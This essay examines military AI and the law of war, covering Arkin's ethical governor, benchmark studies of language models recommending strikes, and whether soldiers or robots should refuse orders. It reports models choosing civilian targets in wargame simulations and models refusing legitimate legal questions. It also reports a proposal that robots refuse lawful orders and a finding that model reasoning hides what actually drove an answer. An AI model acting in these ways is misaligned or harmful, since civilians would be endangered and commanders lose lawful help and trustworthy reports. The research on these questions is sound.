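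Arkin does not claim that the governor could handle this village. He told Weng that his team had not tried to encode all the laws of war, and that such robots should have narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would allow them only in high-intensity wars between states, not in modern counterinsurgency, where armed civilians are most common.

### Criticisms of the governor

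The governor's most serious weakness is that it depends on correct labels. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has long argued that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Limiting robots to narrow tasks, as Arkin does, partly addresses this problem, since a robot hunting tanks in a desert needs to make fewer distinctions than one on patrol. But a war between states can move into a town, and someone would then have to withdraw the robots in time.

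In a paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin himself acknowledged that ethical rules are hard to encode because they are vague and often conflict. He thought ethical software for the battlefield was probably "a decade or two away".

Arkin still expects robots to do better than soldiers eventually. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure about a target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin mentions the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. One explanation is that the crew interpreted new information as evidence of the attack they already expected. Arkin thinks engineers can build robots that avoid this mistake, but a recognition program trained on pictures of gunmen could make a similar one.

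Schieman objects that the comparison overlooks that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires. He considers this understanding a moral achievement even when they fail to act on it. He quotes a colleague, Richard Schoonhoven, as saying that machines "aren't even stupid". A defender of Arkin could answer that the farmer would rather meet a machine that spares him than a soldier who understands the law but kills him anyway.

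Other critics worry about responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that somebody must be answerable for a war crime, and that it would be unfair to blame a commander for what a fully autonomous robot did. In response, Arkin and colleagues designed a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, the operator must read each obligation that authorises lethal force and tick a box to accept it, confirm that his training covers the prohibitions, and consider how experts judged similar missions. He then gives a final authorisation.

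Arkin and colleagues concede that it would be naive to expect the operator's approval of the rules to solve every problem of responsibility. It works best when the fault lies in the rules, because the operator has read them. If the robot kills the farmer because it mistook him for a fighter, the operator will have approved a good rule against killing civilians. The operator may still be to blame for sending the robot into the village, but approving the rule doesn't establish that.

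The design also lets a person override a prohibition. Arkin and colleagues borrow the idea from Walzer, who thought that leaders might have to break the laws of war when facing an "imminent catastrophe". The robot could never override a prohibition on its own, and a commander who did would have to accept responsibility. But the ban on deliberately attacking civilians has no exception for emergencies, so an override could make the robot carry out an attack that is unlawful even when ordered.

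The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects that nobody can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning. Arkin largely agrees. He told Weng that he had kept machine learning out of the military design because a robot might widen its definition of a target. The only component that adapts, which he calls the ethical adaptor, can only make the robot more cautious. When an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, the adaptor makes it less likely to fire in similar circumstances, and after enough errors the robot stops firing altogether. Arkin compares this to guilt. However, the adaptor would not respond to the farmer's death if the robot still had him recorded as a fighter.

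### A robot that could not choose

Correct facts do not resolve a conflict between two duties that the rules treat as equally strong. In 2014 Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol gave a small robot a simple version of Asimov's First Law. It had to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It predicted the result of each possible action and chose the safest. With one "person" in danger, it succeeded every time. When two were heading for the hole, it sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 trials it lost so much time switching between them that both fell in.

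The Bristol researchers later put a separate ethical layer on top of a robot's ordinary controller, according to UNODA, and tested it on two small humanoid robots. British researchers working on unmanned civilian aircraft have used formal proofs to check that an aircraft low on fuel or facing an intruder will choose the most ethical plan available. Both projects depend on people to decide which outcomes or plans are better.

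### Ethical Control

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) at the US Naval Postgraduate School wanted to catch such problems before a mission starts. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* describes their format for missions, which officers can read and software can check. They modelled it on a ship's crew, in which junior sailors turn the rudder, others carry out tasks such as searching an area, and the captain sets the ship's goals. Most ethical decisions belong at the captain's level.

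A mission in this format is a chart of goals. Each goal can end in one of three ways: the robot succeeds, it fails and cannot recover, or it detects that continuing would break an ethical constraint. Brutzman and colleagues distinguish the last two because they usually require different responses. Part of the patrol's mission might look like this.

| Goal | If the robot succeeds | If it fails for good | If it is about to break a constraint |
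|---|---|---|---|
| Search the hillside | Identify anyone it finds | Return to base | Leave the restricted area |
| Identify the man with the rifle | Ask the commander what to do | Ask a soldier to look | Move back and wait |
| Stop him, if the commander agrees | Continue the patrol | Return to base | Hold fire and call a soldier |

The chart improves on the governor in one respect, because it gives the robot another task. The governor can stop the robot from shooting the farmer but does not specify what it should do instead. A constraint can also require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

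The checking software contains a description of the mission and of each robot. Each robot's description lists the goals the robot can carry out and the constraints it can recognise it is about to break. The software can prove that the robots are capable of the mission, that no path through the chart leads a robot to break a constraint, and that at least one path could achieve the goals. If the patrol's mission requires the robot to recognise civilians and the robot's description does not include that ability, the software can reject the mission before anybody leaves the base.

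But the proof assumes the description is accurate. If an engineer records that the robot recognises civilians when it does so only in good light, the software will still approve the mission. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the robot can interpret its situation well enough to notice an imminent breach. They also assume that whoever plans the mission has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. Ethical Control therefore checks how a commander has resolved the conflict between the two orders, but does not resolve it itself.

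The logic also caused difficulties. The researchers gave up an early version in the programming language Prolog because some checks might never have finished. They later allowed missions to contain loops, but only with time limits to make sure the missions end. The language they use now treats missing information as unknown, not false, so if the planner forgets to name a required human supervisor, the software may infer that an unnamed one exists when it should report a mistake. Brutzman and colleagues were looking for a replacement without this problem.

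The tests took place in simulation and at sea. Work with two underwater robots, Phoenix and Aries, helped to shape the mission format. Arkin's UNODA paper describes a test in which an underwater robot had to search an area without entering forbidden regions, and it did so. This is a real conflict between a task and a prohibition, but the robot needed only to compare its position with a map, which is not a way to determine whether a man with a rifle is a civilian.

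### Language models at war

Brutzman and colleagues distrust systems that learn by collecting rewards, because they may learn to pursue the reward for completing a mission at the expense of ethical behaviour. Armies have nevertheless become interested in another kind of machine learning, language models. The US military has paid for systems that use them to draft plans and suggest courses of action, though the models do not yet choose whom a patrol shoots. Thunderforge, a project it awarded to Scale AI and partners in 2025, is meant to draft operations plans and orders for commanders in Europe and the Pacific.

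*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets such models choose in a fictional war that begins when Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. One model played all six countries in the region, including a powerful ally of Eastland and a neutral mediator. On each of 14 days, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30 and send unlimited messages. A model, prompted separately, then summarised the consequences for the next day.

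Half of the 30 actions were not strikes, and ranged from peace talks to sanctions. The other 15 were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The list openly described the harm involved, for instance that the strike on a refugee camp would cause extensive civilian harm. The models had instructions to treat their decisions as though they had real consequences for human lives, but no reminder of the law.

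Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. He ran the simulated war 30 times with each model, ten times each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He measured legal risk by the average numbers of strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets per simulation. He measured moral risk by the average number of civilian deaths he assigned to each strike on either kind of target, and by the number he assigned to the worst strike in each simulation.

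The assigned death tolls came from a database of real conflicts. For each kind of target, he averaged the three deadliest events he could clearly identify between 2015 and 2024, which gave 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The idea came from the US military, which has used similar estimates to decide when a strike needs higher-level approval. In Iraq in 2003, the threshold was reportedly 30 expected civilian deaths.

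| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About a third | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 16.83 | 14.77 | 17.43 |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | 0.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 | 16.0% | 12.7% | 47.3% |
| Assigned deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, days 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
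| Assigned deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, days 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

Every model attacked civilian targets in some simulations and did so more often as the war went on. LLaMA was the worst on every measure. Its worst strikes had higher assigned death tolls than GPT-4o's, and the difference was statistically significant. The only clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. The region made little difference, although Gemini and LLaMA chose more dual-use targets in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

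Six countries with three actions a day could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were at most about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. But a planner who suggests bombing a refugee camp even once in a war is unacceptable. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge. Many would be lawful, because a bridge that carries enemy tanks can be a military target, but the simulation did not include the details a lawyer would need to assess them.

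Drinkall thinks that offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged them to be aggressive, and that different wording might have changed their behaviour. He did not test people in the same simulation, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. The models were also playing roles, including an aggressor country described as prepared to escalate. Some of the strikes may reflect a model's portrayal of such a country rather than what it would recommend to an army that had asked for lawful options.

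The death tolls are rough as well. The figure for hospitals depends heavily on one event with 471 reported deaths; the other two average 80. Drinkall also gives two death tolls for the same refugee camp, 86 in one list and 64 in another. He presents the figures as a way to compare models, not as predictions. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 date from 2024, and all three companies have since released newer models.

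### Can they state the rules?

Ignorance of the law does not seem to explain the civilian strikes. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions from the American law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the Defense Department's ethics regulation. In one question, an attack on an important target will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer combines the rules on proportionality and precautions.

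GPT-4o answered 95.4 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 answered 94.1 per cent. Most of the others scored above 90 per cent, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, both from 2025. The weakest, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1 per cent. GPT-4o could usually pick out the correct rule in an exam, yet it attacked civilians in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tasks are very different, because the law is plainly the subject of an exam question, whereas Drinkall gave the model a country to run and never mentioned the law.

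The exam was also fairly easy. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent, and some wrong answers are absurd. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, although people checked them against the original texts. Some questions are unrelated to fighting, such as one about an official's duty to answer inquiries about a general's financial disclosure. The models tested did worse when they had to weigh competing values or decide how to treat prisoners than when they only had to notice a fact. Johns and colleagues say that a good score does not make a model ready for autonomous use.

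A few models refused to answer legitimate questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, nine, including some about the law of neutrality. In other models, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off filters against violence. Such a refusal leaves an officer without advice and is poor evidence that the model would object to an unlawful attack.

### Newer models and harder cases

Drinkall describes a test in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted how often the models refused. He thinks such tests are useful but incomplete, because many real decisions are less obvious. An order to bomb a school is easier to recognise as unlawful than an order to neutralise armed persons in a village where farmers carry rifles.

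*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more ambiguous cases and newer models. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with problems such as human shields, protected buildings and military equipment near a hospital, and removed the names of countries and places. They asked the models to recommend what to do, rather than which rule applied. They then scored the quality of the models' tactics and measured how often the recommendations complied with the law, how often the models mentioned the legal constraints that applied, and how often they refused to answer.

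| Model | Mentioned the constraints | Complied with the law | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
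| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The best models, from early 2026, did far better than the three small ones, which are the kind that could run on a robot without a link to a data centre. Li and colleagues compressed the small models to save memory, which made them perform even worse. In its most compressed form, Llama 3.2 3B complied with the law only 7.5 per cent of the time. It still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision on a powerful laptop, long enough for the villager to fire many shots.

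Models that mentioned the relevant constraints complied more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations occur because a model fails to detect that a rule applies. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent. The large commercial models erred mostly on difficult questions of proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protection. Asking models to reason before they answered reduced violations.

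The patrol's village would be among the harder settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions in open country but 0.80 in towns, and other models' scores dropped more. All the models did worse in insurgencies than in wars between states. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to fighters without uniforms, who may include armed children and old people.

How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but when it answered, it complied with the law less often. All the commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar.

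The exact scores should be treated with caution. The three language models that judged the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, were also among those tested. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, took the top two places. Li and colleagues also date all their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until 5 March, so either the dates or the model's name must be wrong. These problems might explain the gap of a few points between Claude and GPT, but they are unlikely to explain the large gap between big and small models.

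### Is lawful behaviour enough?

Schieman asks whether a future model that recommended lawful actions in every test would be following the law or merely behaving as if it were. He uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, on which someone follows a rule only if he accepts it and his acceptance explains what he does. For example, Schieman wore shoes while typing his article. This conformed to a rule requiring people to wear shoes at the computer, but he was not following such a rule, because none explained why he wore them.

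A machine that had learned from examples of lawful conduct might conform to the law in this way. Schieman thinks it would learn something close to the ban on attacking civilians, but that nobody could be sure exactly what. If all the civilians in its examples were unarmed, for instance, it might learn never to shoot unarmed people. It would pass every test based on those examples, because the difference between its rule and the real one would show only when a civilian was armed, but it would shoot the armed farmer.

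One argument for judging a robot by its results is that the farmer benefits if it spares him, whether or not it understands the law. Soldiers who obey only because they fear punishment also keep civilians alive, and armies do not dismiss them for their motive. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who points out that the law of armed conflict addresses only human beings. On that view, a machine cannot obey or break the law, and the commander who uses it has the duty to follow the law.

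The machine's inner workings still matter, because the commander has to predict what it will do. Testing is one way to do this, but it takes a great many tests. If a robot makes a fatal mistake with probability *p* in each encounter, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A robot with an error rate of one in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 3,000 encounters. An army would therefore need about 3,000 flawless tests to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower than that. A perfect score on 136 scenarios would only show that the rate was probably below 2.2 per cent.

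Those sums are also valid only if the tests resemble the encounters the robot will face. An explicit rule helps when they do not, because an engineer can read it and see that it covers armed civilians as well as unarmed ones. An engineer can check the governor's rule this way, but not the recognition software that decides who counts as a civilian. That software normally learns from examples too, so most robots with written rules would still depend on learning to classify the farmer, the step at which he is most at risk.

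### Schieman's remarks on brittle learning

Schieman also had a practical reason for doubt. In his article, published in February 2024 in a journal issue dated 2022, he called machine learning "notoriously brittle". He thought such systems work well on cases close to their training data but struggle with new tasks and even small changes of context. He allowed that progress might come faster than expected, since larger models had begun to show abilities that smaller ones lacked.

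The part about new tasks now looks too pessimistic for the largest models. No one has reported training Claude Opus 4.6 specifically on the WARBENCH scenarios, and Li and colleagues discarded any scenario that their checks suggested a model had memorised. It still recommended lawful action in 92 per cent of cases. Language models can also quote the law and apply it to a new description, so they do not fit neatly into Schieman's category of machines that have no explicit representation of it. An army could put Article 51 into a model's instructions and ask it to reason from the text.

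It is less certain that the quoted rule would determine what the model does. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A model might likewise cite the protection of civilians but choose its target for some other reason. On Boghossian's account, it would then not be following the rule it cited.

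Schieman's point about small changes of context has held up better. The models in Drinkall's study became more willing to attack civilians over 14 simulated days, though the law had not changed. In WARBENCH, whether a model answered depended partly on the scenario's region, and all nine models performed much worse when the researchers removed information or added contradictory reports. Patrols usually have incomplete information, and villagers may well contradict one another.

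Johns and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A language model would propose a plan, and a separate program would check it against the law and refer anything doubtful to a person. The checking program would be similar to Arkin's governor. In Drinkall's simulations, a single rule against civilian targets would have stopped every civilian strike, because his list of actions already labelled the civilian targets. In the village, though, the program would first have to determine that the man with the rifle is a farmer.

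## When must an order be refused, and could a machine refuse it?

A soldier ordered to shoot the farmer may face a court-martial for disobedience if he refuses and a trial for murder if he obeys. Under military law, soldiers should assume that their orders are lawful, but they have no excuse for carrying out one that is obviously criminal. Some writers have hoped that a machine would refuse unlawful orders more reliably because it would not fear a court-martial.

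### The duty to obey and its limit

Armies need soldiers to act quickly on orders whose reasons they may not know, so the law makes disobedience risky. An American court-martial may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and in wartime a soldier who wilfully disobeys an officer can face the death penalty. A soldier who refuses an unlawful order commits no offence, but he has to refuse before any court has ruled that the order is unlawful.

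Soldiers who obey an unlawful order risk prosecution for carrying it out. After the Second World War, defendants at Nuremberg could cite superior orders only as a reason for a lighter sentence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is more lenient. It excuses a soldier who commits a war crime under orders if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A manifestly unlawful order is one whose illegality would be obvious to any reasonable soldier. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

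Some orders are therefore unlawful but not manifestly so, and countries differ on when a soldier may refuse them. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* contrasts the United States, where a soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, with Germany, where orders must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. In 2005 a German federal court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because he thought it might support the invasion of Iraq.

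### Kafr Qasim and My Lai

On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police brought forward the start of a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border. Many people from the village of Kafr Qasim were out at work and did not know. Major Shmuel Malinki had ordered his men to shoot anyone they found outdoors after the curfew began. When an officer asked about villagers coming home from work, Malinki replied with an Arabic phrase meaning "may God have mercy on them". The police killed nearly 50 villagers, including women and children.

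A military court convicted Malinki and seven others in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it like a black flag. The illegality has to be plain to anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not corrupt, so a technical fault that only a lawyer would notice is not enough. The court gave Malinki 17 years, but after reductions and pardons all eight men were free by 1960.

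American courts use a similar test. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said he had followed the orders of his captain, Ernest Medina, who denied ordering the killing of civilians and was later acquitted. The judge at Calley's court-martial told the jury that obedience was no defence if a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful. The jury convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued for a standard that even the least intelligent soldier could meet, but the court held in 1973 that Calley would not have met that standard either.

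In both massacres, some people refused to take part. Officers in villages near Kafr Qasim let people who returned late go home. At My Lai, several soldiers would not shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety.

### An order that becomes unlawful in use

The order to "neutralise armed persons" is not manifestly unlawful, because the patrol can carry it out lawfully by disarming the farmer and shooting the villager who is firing. The order becomes unlawful only if a soldier takes it as a reason to shoot someone the law protects, and his guilt then depends largely on what he knew.

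Article 33 does not excuse a soldier who watches the farmer with his animals for ten minutes, realises that he is harmless, and shoots him because the order covers anyone with a rifle. A soldier who honestly mistakes the farmer for a fighter does not need Article 33, because he does not intend to attack a civilian, although some national laws might punish his carelessness.

The difficult case is a soldier who knows that the farmer is a civilian but believes the law lets him shoot any armed man. His mistake is about the law, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable soldier would have made it. The American personnel in Uruzgan who treated armed men of military age as combatants held a similar belief. Bad training could make an unlawful order look normal to a whole unit, which would strengthen each soldier's defence and shift more of the blame to the officers who trained them.

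### Refusing, reinterpreting and asking

A soldier who doubts the order has three main options.

| Response | What he does about the farmer | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Tells his commander he will not shoot | Does not depend on the commander's agreement | Punishment if a court finds the order lawful |
| Reinterpret | Takes "armed persons" to mean "armed persons who are fighting", and leaves him alone or disarms him | Quick, and needs no radio | The commander may not learn that his order was badly worded |
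| Ask | Calls his commander and describes the man | Can correct the order for the whole patrol and leaves a record | Takes time, and the answer may be worse than the order |

Reinterpreting the order is usually the natural choice, because most commanders want their orders carried out lawfully. But a soldier can also guess that his commander wants more violence than he has openly ordered. Calley and Medina gave incompatible accounts of what Medina had told the company, which suggests how much an officer can leave his men to guess.

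Asking about an order is safer if there is time. At Kafr Qasim, Malinki's answer was terrible, but after hearing it his officers could no longer claim that the order was ambiguous. The best time for the patrol to ask is before it leaves the base, when nobody is pointing a rifle at anyone. Soldiers also have to believe that they can ask without damaging their careers. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation.

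### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video telling American troops that they can refuse illegal orders, and whether troops have that freedom has been in dispute since. The lawmakers did not say which orders they meant, according to *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026). At the time, US forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that the government said were smuggling drugs, and some American officers and allied governments had questioned whether the attacks were legal.

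Comic Sands' *Mark Kelly Speaks Out In Blistering Video* reproduces a post in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the video "sows doubt and confusion" and puts troops in danger. Hegseth then tried to punish Senator Mark Kelly, one of the six, who still draws military pay as a retired Navy captain. Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* reports that Hegseth, in a letter of censure, accused Kelly of having "counseled disobedience". Kelly's lawyers answered that he had only restated military law, under which orders are presumed lawful unless they are "patently illegal".

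In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the six, and two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked Hegseth from punishing Kelly. Two of the three appeal judges who heard the case in May sounded sympathetic to Kelly, and one observed that the Naval Academy teaches the same principle. The injunction was still in force in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Says Trump Ordered All Military Operations*. But Leon's ruling concerns a retired officer's freedom of speech and does not decide whether any order was unlawful.

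The boat strikes raise that question. In September 2026 Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe they were murders and said the campaign could amount to crimes against humanity. By then it had killed 223 people, according to *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026). The Trump administration maintains the strikes are lawful because the United States is in an armed conflict with drug-trafficking groups it has designated as terrorists. If the administration is right, some of the people on the boats may be lawful targets, but if Saul is right, they are at most criminals whom the authorities should arrest.

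A junior service member in a helicopter can hardly settle that dispute. A special operations veteran told Campbell that a door gunner might know only that he was going after drug traffickers. Wes Bryant, who once led assessments of civilian harm at the Pentagon, said anyone involved in planning a strike can object. But a gunner who refuses an order the military considers lawful may be punished at once and lose his career, while prosecution for obeying it is a remote possibility.

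One strike is much closer to a black-flag case. According to the congressional resolution described in IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Kept His Job After House Republicans Voted To Look Away*, an attack on 2 September 2025 left two men alive in the water, and a second strike about 45 minutes later killed them as they clung to the wreckage. The Defense Department's law of war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. The administration has defended the second strike as a lawful attack meant to destroy the boat.

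The dispute also covers rules of engagement. In March 2026 Hegseth said the air campaign against Iran had "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement", as quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*. He had argued at his confirmation hearing that enemies take advantage of restrictive rules, according to sickofthis in *The Pattern Is the Point*, an opinion newsletter critical of him. Looser rules can still be lawful, but they give soldiers less protection against their own mistakes.

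Critics point to the strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war, which killed about 170 people, most of them children. Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* cites defence officials who said that US intelligence had recorded that the building had become a school, but that the strike's planners never received the information. If that is correct, teaching the missile crew to refuse illegal orders would not have saved the children, because the crew had no reason to think the order was illegal, but better checking might have. Hegseth had cut the staff who work on preventing and investigating civilian casualties by about 90 per cent, against the advice of senior officers (Rose and Allam 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). By August the Pentagon was considering restoring some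 of the posts.

On 9 November 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth over matters including the boat strikes, the cuts to civilian protection and the treatment of Kelly. The House voted 211 to 204 the next day to send them to a committee, which effectively killed them, though Democrats could try again after they take control of Congress in January (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). Hegseth said that every operation was lawful and that the articles "criminalize the war fighters who execute lawful orders" (The Post Millennial, *House Republicans block Hegseth impeachment effort in 211 to 204 vote*).

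Hegseth has a point that troops cannot function if they suspect every order, and a general reminder about illegal orders does little to help them with a doubtful one. But punishing people for giving that reminder makes it harder for soldiers to ask questions, and asking about a doubtful order is how a soldier can avoid both disobeying and committing a crime.

### Would a robot refuse more reliably?

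Lin and colleagues thought robots could be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. A robot feels no anger or fear, and it could also record what the soldiers around it do and report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them. At My Lai, a robot with a working ban on shooting unarmed captives would not have shot them, even if Calley had ordered it to.

They also proposed a "slave morality" for military robots, under which the robots would follow rules that people had chosen for them and have no moral aims of their own. Such a robot could still refuse a lieutenant's order if its software forbade the attack, because it would be obeying the people who wrote the software. Thompson, by contrast, acted on his own judgement. The robot could restrain a lieutenant or a major, but if the government wanted the unlawful attack, it could change the rules and the robot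 would obey.

Lin and colleagues saw a difficulty even with an honest commander. They imagined an officer who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls, and it refuses. The robot may have more information about the house, but the officer may know more about why the attack matters. If the insurgents later kill somebody, it is unclear who is responsible for the refusal. They also suggested that letting robots refuse might encourage soldiers to refuse more often, which could be good or bad.

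### Robot rules of engagement

In 2021, Grimal and Pollard went further and asked whether a future robot should refuse some lawful orders. They compared such a robot to the aircraft system that lowers the nose when a pilot is about to stall. Their robot would apply "robot rules of engagement", a series of checks in which separate components each make one determination. It would keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality. It would also look for signs that an order was driven by revenge, self-preservation or another human weakness, and would reject the order if it found any, even if the attack was lawful.

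They base this partly on the duty to take precautions before an attack. They argue that if a machine can catch a commander's mistakes, the commander may have a duty to use it and to respect its refusals. They apply the idea to an order to launch nuclear weapons, where a mistake could kill millions.

Rejecting an order because of its motive is the least convincing part of the proposal. A soldier who asks the robot to stop the villager who is shooting at him is motivated by self-preservation, but his request is lawful. A commander's hatred of the enemy does not make an attack on a legitimate target illegal. Grimal and Pollard also assume that future robots will be capable enough for people to treat them as "conscious", at least at first sight. That is a large assumption, because such a machine may have trouble recognising a surrender.

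The aircraft comparison also weakens their argument. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

### The freedom not to shoot

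Besides refusing unlawful orders, soldiers can spare someone they may lawfully kill, as Orwell did with the man holding up his trousers. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base their case against fully autonomous weapons on this freedom. They assume for the sake of argument that such weapons would follow the law at least as well as soldiers do.

They start from the fact that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. They argue that an autonomous weapon could constantly use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target, which could make a war far deadlier even without any war crimes.

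Other writers have argued that machines lack compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky see merit in this but note the obvious reply that machines also lack cruelty. They base their own argument on choice. A soldier may hold his fire out of pity, principle or an impulse nobody can explain, and the person in his sights can hope he will. Shany and Shereshevsky think this possibility matters to the dignity of both people, because neither has to regard the killing as already settled. They quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who holds that a killer robot lacks "the ability to do otherwise".

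They therefore want a human operator to be able to intervene in each decision to attack. They find some support for this in the principle of humanity, and more in human rights law, which they think could take precedence on a problem that nobody foresaw when states wrote the treaties on war. But they concede that governments may not accept new duties drawn from general principles. Melzer used similar reasoning in his proposal on using the least harmful means, and many governments and lawyers rejected it.

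Not every autonomous weapon would use as much force as the law allows, however. Arkin's governor allows an attack only if a person has also required it, and a commander could program a robot never to shoot a man who is running away. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine able to show restraint would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also suggest that programmed mercy would still be a fixed outcome. That reply assumes that unpredictability is valuable. A robot could spare one lawful target in ten at random, which would give each target some hope, but few people would regard this as respect.

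Soldiers also have less freedom in practice than the argument implies. A soldier ordered to neutralise the villager is no longer merely permitted to shoot, because he may be punished for sparing the man. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise these pressures but think he can still refuse to pull the trigger. They accept that their argument could fail if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced death and suffering.

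### Wrong refusals and reprogrammed robots

A robot that can refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. As an invented example, suppose commanders give 1,000 orders to fire, ten of them unlawful, and the robot refuses 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 59 orders, but only nine or ten of those (about 16 per cent) would be unlawful. After a few weeks, the soldiers might stop taking its refusals seriously.

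The harm from wrong refusals depends on what happens next. If the robot explains its objection and a person can check it within seconds, 50 wrong refusals may be only a nuisance. But if the villager is shooting at the patrol, a single one could get a soldier killed. The robot would also carry out some unlawful orders, and a commander might take its compliance as proof that they were lawful.

Commanders may object that they cannot lead a force that might refuse their orders. Written rules partly meet this objection, because an officer can learn in advance which orders the robot will reject but cannot know when a soldier will refuse on grounds of conscience. Software that has learned to recognise civilians from examples is less predictable. An enemy could also exploit the robot by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks or sending fighters forward with their hands raised.

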